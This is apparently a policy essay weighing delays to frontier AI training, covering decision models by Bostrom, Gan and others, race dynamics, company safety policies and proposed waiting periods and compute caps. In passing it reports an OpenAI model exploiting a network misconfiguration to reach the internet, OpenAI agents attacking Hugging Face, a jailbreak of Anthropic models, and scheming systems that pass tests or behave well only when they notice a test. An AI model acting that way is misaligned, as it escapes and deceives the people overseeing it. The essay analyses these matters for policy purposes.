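Waiting for evidence can also have opposite effects, depending on who waits. A company that waits holds its system back, while a government that waits before regulating usually lets companies go ahead. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) warn that governments can systematically neglect some risks if they demand too much evidence before acting.

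### Choices that nobody can undo

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that irreversible choices have an extra disadvantage while information is still arriving. Suppose a government is thinking of flooding a valley to build a dam. If it waits a year, it may know more about what the valley is worth and can still build, but once it builds, it can't use anything it learns later. The dam's expected benefits should therefore be large enough to make up for this lost opportunity as well as the ordinary costs. Henry added that planners who replace uncertain outcomes with their averages will choose irreversible options too often.

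Compared with waiting, the board loses 2.8 by approving A today if the perfect test is coming and 0.9 if the weaker one is, minus the loss from the delay. If no useful evidence is coming, it loses nothing by approving A today, so irreversibility alone is not a reason to wait.

Waiting can also be irreversible, for instance if a rival gains a permanent lead. Developers may be able to get some evidence only by building something. B would show how a somewhat more capable system behaves. If nobody could learn this any other way, the argument would support choosing B over waiting, as long as people could survive B's failure.

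Competition can eliminate the value of waiting. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies real options analysis, the branch of finance that values the ability to postpone an investment, to the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. The paper describes a "suicide region" in which companies develop AGI as fast as they can even though they expect to lose by doing so.

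### Bostrom's model of when to launch

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), compares building superintelligence to a risky operation for a fatal disease. Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive today, who have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence. He assumes that with superintelligence, medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only choice is between launching now and never launching, launching gives a longer expected life unless the risk that it kills everyone is above 97%. If superintelligence would add only 20 years of life, that threshold falls to 33%.

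Waiting is worthwhile if safety work reduces the risk fast enough. Let p₀ be the risk of launching today, r the rate at which safety work reduces it, m₀ the yearly death rate before launch (1/40) and m₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400). The best time to wait is

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

or zero if this is negative. The table gives some of the results.

| Share of the remaining risk removed each year | Risk today 5% | Risk today 20% | Risk today 50% | Risk today 80% |
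|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Waits are longest when progress is fairly slow, because the work is soon done if progress is fast and waiting achieves little if it is very slow.

The formula also gives the risk at launch, which is (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r) whenever some waiting is worthwhile. With 10% progress a year, this is about 19%, far above the 0.25% that Greenblatt thought a company could accept. The figure is so high because everyone in the model would die fairly soon even if the AI were never launched.

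The 40-year figure also overstates how many people would die during a wait. In the model, 2.5% of people die each year, which would be 200 million deaths. But Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or 0.8% of the world's people. With that rate in the formula, the eight-month wait in the table becomes about 11 years. This correction is rough, since the death rate of people now alive will rise as they age, but it shows how sensitive the results are to the assumed death rate.

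In a more detailed version, Bostrom supposes that safety work speeds up once developers have the actual system to study. He assumes that progress is very fast for weeks or months, fast for about another year, and then slows. Under these assumptions, the best plan, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is often to reach AGI quickly and then pause for a few months to a few years before deploying it.

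He also adds tests, which the decision-maker runs each time safety work has cut the risk by a fifth. The decision-maker starts with no idea which of seven values, from 1% to 99%, the risk is. A system's chance of failing each test equals its risk of causing a catastrophe, so a system with a 20% risk fails 20% of the time. The best policy is to launch early if the system keeps passing and later if it keeps failing. This is a better way to think about delay than choosing a date in advance. But a scheming system might pass nearly every test, and the decision-maker would then launch it early.

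Bostrom took the mortality figures from population statistics but assumed the starting risk, the speed of safety progress, the quality of the tests and the 1,400-year lifespan. He says the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, nevertheless reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances.

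The largest assumption is ethical. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* cites Bostrom's argument, made two decades ago, that a delay of over 10 million years could be justified if it cut existential risk by one percentage point. He gave people who might live in the future the same weight as people alive today. Board members who accept the same probabilities but weigh future people differently could therefore disagree about the right delay by a factor of millions.

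### Why companies race at a loss

Bostrom's model has a single decision-maker, whereas *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models several companies, each dividing its resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a company's chance of being first, while safety lowers the chance of catastrophe. As the number of companies grows, each puts a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous. Above a certain number of companies, they keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good.

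They do this because a catastrophe would hurt them whether or not they took part. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rival is going ahead with a 20% chance of catastrophe. A catastrophe would cost the company 60, and winning the race would gain it 10. If it stays out, its expected loss is 0.2 × 60 = 12. If it joins, the chance of catastrophe rises to 22%, but the company wins half the time if there is no catastrophe. Its expected loss is

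0.22 × 60 − 0.78 × 0.5 × 10 = 9.3

so it joins. With no rival and a 20% risk, building AGI would mean an expected loss of 4, and the company would leave it alone.

The model is purely theoretical. It assumes that being first is enormously valuable and that catastrophe is possible, and it describes the direction of companies' incentives. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the school where two of the economists work, a company that convincingly commits to moving more slowly should lead its competitors to slow down too. A board that decides to wait may therefore achieve more by making the delay public and hard to reverse than by quietly postponing a training run. Restricting companies' resources doesn't always help, because when there are few competitors, companies can put part of any extra resources into safety.

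A company that waits can also learn from its rivals' mistakes. In Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), *AI Safety and Competition*, companies launch too early if being first brings large advantages, and this is more likely when their technology is similar. But they may wait too long, each hoping another will try the technology first.

### Gan's model of safety research

A company could get more safety research by waiting, or by doing more of it in the same time. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Gan (2026) asks where the computing power for the extra research should come from. Gan models the period between an AI that automates machine learning engineering and one that outperforms top human experts in every field. At full speed this period lasts 18 months, and the company uses 50% of its computing power for making models more capable, 5% for safety research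 and 45% for customers.

There are two kinds of risk in the model. State risk builds up every month that an AI system of a given capability exists, because the system has more opportunities to do harm. Step risk comes from training a more capable system, however long that takes. Slowing down adds to state risk and doesn't directly change step risk. But it gives safety researchers more time to work before each level of capability arrives, and what they learn reduces both kinds of risk from then on.

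Gan lets the company withhold a total of about two months of service from its customers over the whole period. Spread evenly, this could raise safety research's share of computing power from 5% to almost 15%. Because of diminishing returns, tripling the computing power speeds up learning by only about 36%. The company does better to use more of the extra computing power early, since early discoveries protect against more of the later risk. With this timing, a 75% chance of catastrophe falls to 51%, and a 25% chance falls to 14%.

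These two results describe the same improvement, because in both the extra research removes about half of the total hazard, the danger added up over the period. Halving the hazard replaces the chance of survival with its square root, so a 25% chance becomes 50% and a 75% chance becomes about 87%, very close to Gan's figures.

Few of the inputs are measurements:

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
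| Chance of catastrophe at full speed | 75%, or 25% in a milder case | Judgement, from an example by the AI Futures Project for the 75% |
| Chance after a 12-month pause at the start | 40%, or 10% in the milder case | Judgement, which Gan chose to match to such a pause |
| Length of the period | 18 months | Judgement |
| Time a rival needs to catch up | 12 months | Judgement |
| Growth of computing power | Doubles every six months | Illustrative, but close to the growth in Anthropic's spending over a recent year |
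| Division of computing power | 50%, 5% and 45% | Assumption. Anthropic's accounts put paying customers at no more than 27–38% of its spending on computing |
| Safety learning that needs no computing power of its own | Half | Assumption |

The 40% in the second row matters most, because Gan uses it to set how productive safety research is. The model isn't evidence that such research works, since it starts from a judgement that a year of research would remove more than half of the hazard. In the main version, Gan also assumes that safety knowledge is as useful for stronger systems as for the systems it was learned from. Anyone who accepts the before-and-after argument would reject that assumption.

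Where to take the computing power from is less certain than the headline result. Taking it from customers came within one percentage point of the best rule Gan tested that could also slow capability research. But this depends on customers being able to use the computing power that becomes free when the period ends. If they can't, slowing capability research is a better way to get extra safety work. It may also be better for a company with accounts like Anthropic's, where at least 73% of computing costs come from uses other than serving paying customers.

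### The case for restraint

Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, argues for being able to slow down because safety work takes time, even if AI systems do most of it. If developers don't have enough time at one stage to make the next stage safe, the next stage could destroy humanity. He says opponents who admit that this could happen have no plan for surviving if it does. He thinks people should at least be "building the brakes" so that they can stop if stronger evidence of danger appears.

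Whether or not there is a case for stopping today, a test has no value as information to a company that would go ahead whatever the result. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes the same point about countries. Much safety research measures risk, and those measurements lose much of their value if competition prevents anyone from acting on them.

How long a delay should last is much less clear. In *We're Not Ready*, written when models were far weaker, Holden Karnofsky put the risk of a world run by misaligned AI at between 10% and 90% if developers built advanced AI soon. He thought even decades might not be enough to prepare. Karnofsky has a financial stake in Anthropic through his marriage to its president, so he was arguing against his own interest. Ideally, he wanted the whole world to pause until people knew how to make some further progress with negligible risk, then take a small step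 and pause again.

Others want to pause later. *AI pause*, which argues for stopping as soon as possible, lists their reasons: more advanced AI would help with safety research during the pause, the public may tolerate only one short pause, and current models aren't dangerous enough yet. Bostrom's more detailed model supports the first reason. But pausing late works only if people recognise the right moment and can stop quickly, and OpenAI took nine days to realise that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face.

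### Lost benefits

If superintelligence would have ended all death immediately, delaying it by a year would result in about 62 million deaths. This is an upper limit, because new treatments would take time to develop and reach people. With 8 billion people alive, cutting the risk of extinction by 0.8 percentage points would save about as many lives in expectation. Even someone who cares only about people alive today should therefore accept a year's delay if it reduces the risk by more than 0.8 percentage points.

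In Gan's milder case, a year's pause reduces the risk by 15 points. A sceptic who thinks safety research is only a tenth as effective would still expect a reduction of about 1.5 points. The loss of benefits is a much better argument against a long delay in which researchers learn little than against a pause like this. It also carries more weight for people who are old or seriously ill because, as Bostrom points out, they have less to lose from an early launch and less time to wait.

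### Rivals

The most common objection to waiting is that someone else will go ahead. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, published by RAND, models the United States and China as players in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by acting against the other, no matter what the other does. In the model, both economies grow fastest if the two countries cooperate, but in equilibrium the countries sabotage each other.

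*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* disputes this comparison. Whether the comparison fits depends on how dangerous racing is. A country has a reason to race if it would probably win safely against a cautious rival. If it might well lose control of its own system, it may prefer to hold back as long as it can see its rival doing the same. In that case, each country needs ways to check on the other more than it needs extra speed.

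In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Parrack (2026) argues that the United States could slow AI development without unacceptable risk to its national security. Parrack assumes the safety case for slowing down and considers only national security. American models are only a few months ahead of Chinese ones, but the United States has about nine times as much computing power for AI. A leading American company has perhaps 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart, which might make its research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. The American company could slow down, give up some of its lead, and still have enough computing power to match its rival's pace later.

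Parrack also thinks that slowing down might not delay overall progress much. OpenAI has lost weeks or months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release, and a steadier pace might have avoided some of these.

The nine-to-one ratio is an estimate of what each country has now, and it could become less useful if China pools its computing power while American companies compete with one another, or if export controls on chips fail. Spies could also copy an American model, which would immediately erase the lead in research. Parrack counts the risk of theft as a reason to slow down, because companies need time to improve their security. That seems right if they use the time for it.

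The argument is also about countries, and an American company that waits alone can't rely on its country's advantage because its nearest rivals are other American companies with similar resources. Bostrom thinks the best kind of pause may be one where the leading developer uses up its own lead, since that pause ends automatically when a competitor catches up. But he notes that leads are now a few months at most.

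### Doubts about pause rules

A government could make everyone wait, but the rules might have to keep expanding. According to Robin Hanson's *AI Pause Regs Look Risky*, the cost of having AI answer a fixed set of hard questions has fallen roughly tenfold a year for four years, with a plausible range of threefold to thirtyfold. At that rate, work that costs $1 million today would cost about $1,000 in three years. Regulators who began by watching a few large companies would have to watch more and more organisations, and eventually ordinary computers.

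This is a serious objection to a pause of decades, and Carlsmith makes a similar point about better algorithms, which are harder to monitor than large data centres. The objection is much weaker for a pause of months. At Hanson's central rate, costs fall to about a third in six months, so there would probably still be few enough organisations to monitor. A pause might also slow the fall in costs, since some of it comes from research the pause would stop.

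Chips could keep accumulating during a pause. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which uses Gan's model, computing power keeps growing whatever the company does. After a year's pause, a company would have four times as much, which in the model would double the speed of capability research. Part of the time gained would be lost, and the next steps would come faster than if nobody had paused. Karnofsky had the same worry about bans on large training runs that don't restrict chips and algorithms. He would have welcomed an American law with broad public support, even with weak enforcement at first, but opposed an executive order that the next government would probably cancel.

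Pauses can also last too long. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* gives the example of Germany's 2011 moratorium on nuclear power after Fukushima, which began as a temporary measure and then expanded. Carlsmith argues that agreeing to stop is easier than agreeing on who may start again. Countries would need a way to judge each other's systems without exposing secrets, and a body with the authority to decide who may restart could concentrate power dangerously.

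These objections favour short delays with a stated purpose and a rule for ending them. They count less against a company waiting a few months for a particular result, because such a wait needs no treaty or international inspectors.

### Research that would tell the proposals apart

A delay could make every proposal safer and still leave the board unable to choose between them. Research done during the delay will help with the choice only if its results can support one approach and count against another. The table lists a suggested experiment for each of the four main approaches, all possible on existing models.

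| Approach | Experiment | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Training on written principles | Train the model for a long time on tasks that sometimes reward cheating, then test it in unfamiliar situations | It still describes the principles correctly but no longer follows them |
| Debate | Use questions with arguments too complicated for either debater to check fully | The judge is fooled more often as the debaters become more capable |
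| AI systems doing alignment research | Give the agents a planted fault and no score, and compare their conclusions with the answer | They are confident but wrong |
| Staged temptations | Stage the same temptation with and without signs that it is fake | More capable models behave well only when they notice the signs |

A board that is going to approve something can at least avoid an approach that already fails under conditions this mild.

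It also matters whether the approaches fail together. Suppose the board must choose between two proposals, the first with a 20% chance of failing and the second with a 30% chance, and that a failure costs 40. Without more evidence the board picks the first, with an expected loss of 8. Now suppose research could show whether the first proposal works, so that the board could switch if it doesn't. If failures are independent, the board ends up with a failing proposal only when both fail, and its expected loss is

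0.2 × 0.3 × 40 = 2.4

The research is worth 5.6. If the second proposal would fail in 80% of the cases where the first does, the expected loss is 0.2 × 0.8 × 40 = 6.4, and the research is worth only 1.6. The board would then gain more from developing an approach with different weaknesses than from testing the two it has further.

The board should choose the experiments before it decides how long to wait. If the most useful experiment takes three months, a six-week wait, like the minimum Anthropic announced in November, would end before the result arrived. The board should also write down which result would lead it to approve each proposal.

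## What companies and governments have decided so far

Anthropic provides the clearest recent example of a company choosing to wait before training a model. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that the company had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the explanation that the next generation needs "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time". Anthropic mainly wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy.

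No incident prompted the delay, and Ortutay reports that Anthropic will extend it if the company isn't satisfied with its progress by January. Anthropic therefore set the standard and will judge whether it has met it. The passage announcing the delay doesn't specify a test that the model or its security must pass, so outsiders will find it hard to tell in January whether Anthropic has made the progress it wanted.

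One commenter on the post asked whether the pause was real, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and already planned to spend these weeks on later stages of their training. Another replied that an employee would probably reveal it if the pause were fake. A published record of how the company used its computing power would be better evidence than either commenter's guess.

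Anthropic has also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Eadicicco (2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). After training any model that "advances the frontier", it will try out waiting 14 days before using the model in research on making later models more capable (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

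In September, one of OpenAI's internal models exploited a network misconfiguration to get limited access to the internet. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, reports that OpenAI responded by pausing some training while it strengthened its safeguards. Anthropic's delay is a more useful precedent for a board choosing between proposals, because Anthropic acted before training began, without waiting for a failure.

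### The companies' own policies

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a written policy on catastrophic risk. Until February 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* committed it not to train models beyond certain levels of capability without adequate safeguards. Version 3 replaced that commitment with a conditional one. If Anthropic has a lead over its competitors and can't make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, it must delay development and deployment as needed, but only until it loses that lead. This requirement is weakest when rivals are close behind, and Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, says American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

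The policy also has a threshold for progress accelerated by AI. In a securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic announced that it had met this threshold, based on what it expects from future models rather than what it has observed in current ones. A threshold that a forecast can trigger is useful here because the board has to decide before the system exists.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, April 2025) sets two capability levels. A model with High capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before deploying it. A model with Critical capability could open new routes to severe harm, so OpenAI needs safeguards during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model. The company may relax these requirements if a rival releases a similarly dangerous system without comparable safeguards.

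Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3, September 2025), the company reviews a safety case before releasing a model that has reached a critical capability level. For models that could greatly speed up AI research, it also does this review before large-scale internal use.

All three policies cover release and internal use in more detail than the decision to start training. They rely mainly on testing models for dangerous abilities, so a company usually learns which requirements apply after it has chosen a training method. None requires the company to compare alignment approaches before making that choice.

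### What officials can demand or block

| Rule | What officials can demand | What they can block | Reach over the training method |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A published safety framework, reports on new models and serious incidents, and summaries of the risks from internal use | Nothing, though the state can seek fines | None |
| EU AI Act | Risk assessments, incident reports, technical documents and access to test the model | Supply of the model in the EU | Developers must document their method and their reasons for it |
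| US voluntary framework | Nothing, though companies can offer a model for review before release | Nothing | None |

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes it as a response to the evidence dilemma. Legislators let companies design their own ways of managing risk but required them to disclose the evidence, which officials can check and use to write better rules. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. SB 53 doesn't require a company to promise to compare approaches before training, but a large developer that made this promise in its published framework would have to keep it, because California can fine large developers for breaking their own frameworks.

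The EU AI Act comes closest to regulating the choice of alignment method. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must document their training techniques and main design choices, with the reasons for them, and the European Commission can request this documentation. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to fine developers who break these rules up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Act contains no standard for judging whether a company chose the right alignment approach. It also exempts research and development before a model reaches the market, so it is unclear how far the Act applies to a model that stays inside the company.

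The American framework is harder to assess because the government has not published it. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that leading companies agreed to it at the White House in August. A developer can voluntarily hand over a model for up to 30 days before release, and officials asked for models as close to launch as possible, when nearly all the training is finished. Reports also suggest that the company's own staff would have limited access to the model during the review, which would be unusual.

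The framework appears not to cover models whose weights anyone can download, including the Chinese ones that most worry US officials. Smaller companies fear that customers will prefer models with the government's approval. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group, objects that rules meant to protect the public can't work if only the companies know them.

### The order of June 2026

*America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) describes how the American government forced two of Anthropic's models offline in June 2026 without a settled process for checking the evidence. Security researchers at Amazon reportedly found a way to get round the safeguards against misuse in Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Amazon's chief executive told the Treasury secretary. About a day later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence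 to provide either model to any foreign person, including its own foreign staff. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by shutting the models down for everyone. Public access to Fable 5 returned on 30 June.

Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Rasser notes that it was unclear whether anyone independent had checked Amazon's finding, or whether Anthropic had a fair chance to answer it. The law was also unsettled, because export rules may not apply when a foreigner uses a model that stays on American servers. An Anthropic customer sued on 23 June, arguing that the government had exceeded its authority. Rasser's criticism of the process doesn't depend on whether the order was retaliation, though some people would call it that because the Pentagon had been in a public dispute with Anthropic since March.

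A jailbreak is evidence about a model's safeguards against misuse, not about what the model would do if it had the chance to take over. It may not show that the model is easier to misuse than its rivals, since researchers might be able to jailbreak those too. Officials would have needed to know how long the jailbreak took, what it unlocked, and whether the same method worked on other companies' models.

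The government acted within about a day, and that speed could be essential in a real emergency. Rasser wants Congress to create a review agency with a standard process, new emergency powers and protection from industry influence. With a standard process, a company could know in advance what it must show to get a model back online.

### Amodei's five principles

Anthropic had asked for stronger government powers two days before the order. Its proposal, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, would let the government block the deployment of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe. It would cover only models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, by companies that have over $500 million in AI revenue or spend over $1 billion on AI research and development.

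By November Amodei wanted the government to be able to block training as well. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, quotes much of the plan, which has five principles:

- Risk assessment: a company would assess the risks, including alignment and security, each time it began training a frontier model or using one internally.
- Testing and auditing: government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models.
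- Embedded evaluators: outside evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the same access as employees.
- A speed limit: for perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of later ones. An agency could lengthen this waiting period substantially.
- Pacing: the government would slow development by blocking the training or deployment of models that reached certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety and security.

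The first principle would affect a board most directly because it would require an assessment of alignment risks when the board chooses between proposals. Legislators could make the assessment more useful by requiring the company to name the approaches it rejected and explain why.

Westover's criticism of approval by safety case also applies to the last principle. Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, expects disputes over blocking decisions because the science of risk assessment is immature. Lifland still supports giving the government the power to block, because the alternative is to trust companies to weigh the public's risks against their own benefits.

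### Embedded evaluators

Anthropic voluntarily began working with embedded evaluators, and Amodei writes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence recommends similar steps across the industry. These evaluators can look for problems that a company left out of its own report.

METR's investigation at Anthropic shows the benefits and limits of giving evaluators better access. After examining internal data and interviewing staff, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Investors, officials and rival forecasters used that estimate within weeks. But *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. An embedded evaluator may therefore be unable to show others the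 evidence for its conclusions.

Access also doesn't give evaluators the power to stop anything. OpenAI's own staff saw the agents' messages weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, and the test continued. To do better, embedded evaluators would need a direct route to the board or a regulator, and someone obliged to respond.

Evaluators need independence. Lorica compares private AI testers to the credit rating agencies that banks paid and that gave high grades to many bad mortgage securities before the financial crisis. It favors something like Underwriters Laboratories, which has long used independent standards to test how products fail.

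### Waiting periods and compute caps

A waiting period slows research by making a company use older AI for it. Gould and Bostock (2026) point out in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the newest one. The size of the gap depends on the pace of progress. If some useful measure of a model's ability doubles every 12 months, a 60-day-old model has about 89% of the newest model's ability. If it doubles every two months, the older model has only half. A waiting period therefore has little effect while progress is fairly slow, but a much larger one if progress starts to accelerate sharply.

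The wait also gives people time to test the actual system. OpenAI discovered its agents' attack about 55 days after first noticing their messages, so 14 days might not be enough to find a similar problem, and 60 days would barely be enough.

A compute cap limits the share of a company's computing power that goes into making models more capable. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) suggests a cap of 15% from January 2027, with the rest going to customers, safety research and safeguards. In the paper's example of a company without a cap, about 66% goes to capability research, so the cap would immediately cut that research to less than a quarter of its previous level.

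The website version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) explains how outsiders could check how much of a company's computing goes toward making models more capable. The company would log every job on its chips, including who ran it and what hardware and data it used. It would then classify each job by whether it helped to make models more capable, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. An auditor would verify the totals. The company would also describe about 30 randomly chosen projects that it had classified as unrelated to capability.

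Dean and Larsen concede that this basic version would not work against companies with strong reasons to cheat. They think further measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means six percentage points, a company that reported 15% might be using 21%.

The classification also affects the choice between alignment approaches. Dean and Larsen would count any work that improves capability, even if it also improves safety. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, training through debate raised a model's peak accuracy in mathematics, so a company that tested debate might have to count the work against its cap. Research on detecting hidden objectives probably wouldn't count. A strict cap could therefore push companies towards some approaches for reasons largely unrelated to the safety of the resulting system.

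Amodei's version of a waiting period would stop a company from using a new model to make later ones more capable, but apparently not from using it for alignment research. That would favor proposals to automate alignment research, but it would also mean relying on the new model's work while people were still finding out whether they could trust the model.

Others have proposed stricter rules. In August, *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggested a waiting period of perhaps nine months. Another option in the paper would reserve 70% of computing power for customers and 25% for safety research whose code and results the company would publish, leaving 5% for everything else. As a stopgap, Westover suggests a six-month wait, a limit on computing power for AI research, or both.

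The August proposal also describes an ideal rule, in which outside assessors enforce a maximum risk, such as an existential risk of less than 1% a month. A company that stayed just under that limit for a year would create a total risk of about 11% (1 − 0.99¹²). By comparison, Greenblatt thought a company could accept a risk of 0.25% over its whole lifetime.

### Estimates of the delay

The AI Futures Project has estimated how much some of these measures would delay more advanced AI. Its two milestones are a superhuman AI researcher, which could fully automate AI research, and a top-expert-dominating AI, which could automate nearly all white-collar work. The waiting periods are medians.

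| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week delay of pretraining | 2–3 days before dangerous capabilities arrive |
| 14-day waiting period | About 2 weeks for the first milestone and 4 weeks for the second |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period from January 2027 | About 2 months for the first milestone and 3.5–5 months for the second |
| 15% compute cap from January 2027 | About a year for the intelligence explosion, the rapid acceleration that would follow once AI improves itself |

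The figure in the first row looks surprisingly small, and Lifland thinks the model's estimate is slightly too low. It is small because Anthropic delayed one training run and continued its other research. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial because of what Anthropic could lose in a close race, but six weeks could still have little effect on when dangerous AI arrives. The delay could also be worthwhile if it keeps a thief from copying the next model.

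The year in the last row is a rough estimate, but simple arithmetic suggests it is plausible. Going from 66% to 15% cuts the computing power for capability research by a factor of 4.4. If the company's total computing power doubles every six months, capability research will regain its earlier amount after a little over two doublings, or about 13 months. This calculation ignores any gain from AI doing the research. It also shows that a cap set as a percentage becomes less restrictive as companies buy more chips, unless someone keeps lowering it.

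Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. These figures are close to Lifland's, but both use the AI Futures Project's model, so the agreement is not independent confirmation. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but by these estimates the proposed waiting period would add only about a third of a year.

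Lifland stresses that the figures for the 60- to 90-day wait come from wide distributions, and they rest on the generous assumption that the wait applies to every small improvement in a model. The starting point is uncertain too. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) brought the group's forecasts for a superhuman AI researcher forward to 2027, largely because of METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate.

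ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, changed one assumption in a similar model. AI would improve much more slowly at the part of research judgement that is hard to measure, such as recognising when a good test score won't lead to anything useful. This moved the forecast for top-expert-dominating AI from June 2027 to February 2029. The difference is 20 months, which is longer than any delay in the table.

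*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses a simpler model, in which halving the growth of computing power halves the growth in the length of tasks AI can complete. Its assumptions rule out the case that worries people most, in which AI accelerates its own development through better software alone, so the model can't show how well a rule would work in that case.

Given this much disagreement, the order of the estimates is probably more reliable than their size. A 15% cap is likely to gain more time than a 60-day wait, and a 60-day wait more than a single late training run. elifland and romeo think caps are about as good as waiting periods or slightly better. They would ideally combine the two, because a cap works immediately and a waiting period works best later.

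California may try both a cap and a waiting period. SB 27, which legislators introduced on 8 December 2026, would start both in April 2027, though the percentage and the number of days are not yet set. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, support the bill and have advised one of its co-sponsors, but they find serious loopholes. Both rules exempt models trained with fewer than 10²⁵ calculations. Training methods improve so fast that a new model below this limit might beat the older, larger ones that the waiting period allows, so a company could use the smaller model for its research and hardly slow down. The bill also requires no independent check of companies' figures until October 2028, 18 months after the cap begins.

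### Objections to the proposed rules

Some critics think the rules are far too weak. Lifland would rather pause AI research as soon as possible, and expects that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development and probably an agreement with China. Mowshowitz agrees with much of the legislative plan but considers the standard Anthropic sets for the industry "woefully inadequate". If they are right, a board shouldn't treat compliance with any of these rules as evidence that a proposal is safe.

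Lorica, who considers an AI catastrophe fairly unlikely, doubts that officials could define the AI self-improvement they want to limit. Developers already use AI to write code for their training systems, and it is unclear whether that would count. Lorica also doubts that months of public use would reveal the dangers of giving a model access to a company's research tools. That objection applies less to a waiting period in which evaluators test the model on research tasks than to one that relies on customers to find the problems. Lorica accepts short delays for safety tests as a reasonable compromise.

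*Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) criticizes limits on resources such as computing power because companies could easily game them. Leicht would combine such limits with safety standards and speed limits, and argues that people who want fast progress should help design these rules. Otherwise, frightened politicians may shut down a company or ban new models. The order of June 2026 makes that prediction more believable.

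Another suspicion is that strict rules would benefit the companies that propose them. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its own dominance. The size thresholds in Anthropic's proposal partly address this concern, since they would exempt small companies. But a company that grew large enough to compete with the leaders would still have to meet requirements that the leaders had helped to write.

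People who worry about foreign rivals object that any domestic rule helps China, although Parrack thinks America has enough of an advantage in computing power to slow down somewhat. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, is more worried about losing investment, and argues that much of AI's recent progress comes from its rapid growth. A pause would frighten investors and probably end the boom, in wolajacy's view, perhaps so completely that nobody would ever build superintelligence.

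Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced a six-week delay to a training run, less than two weeks after the company went public. One day's trading is weak evidence, and the delay is much milder than the pause wolajacy has in mind, but the rise suggests that a company can postpone a training run without losing its investors.
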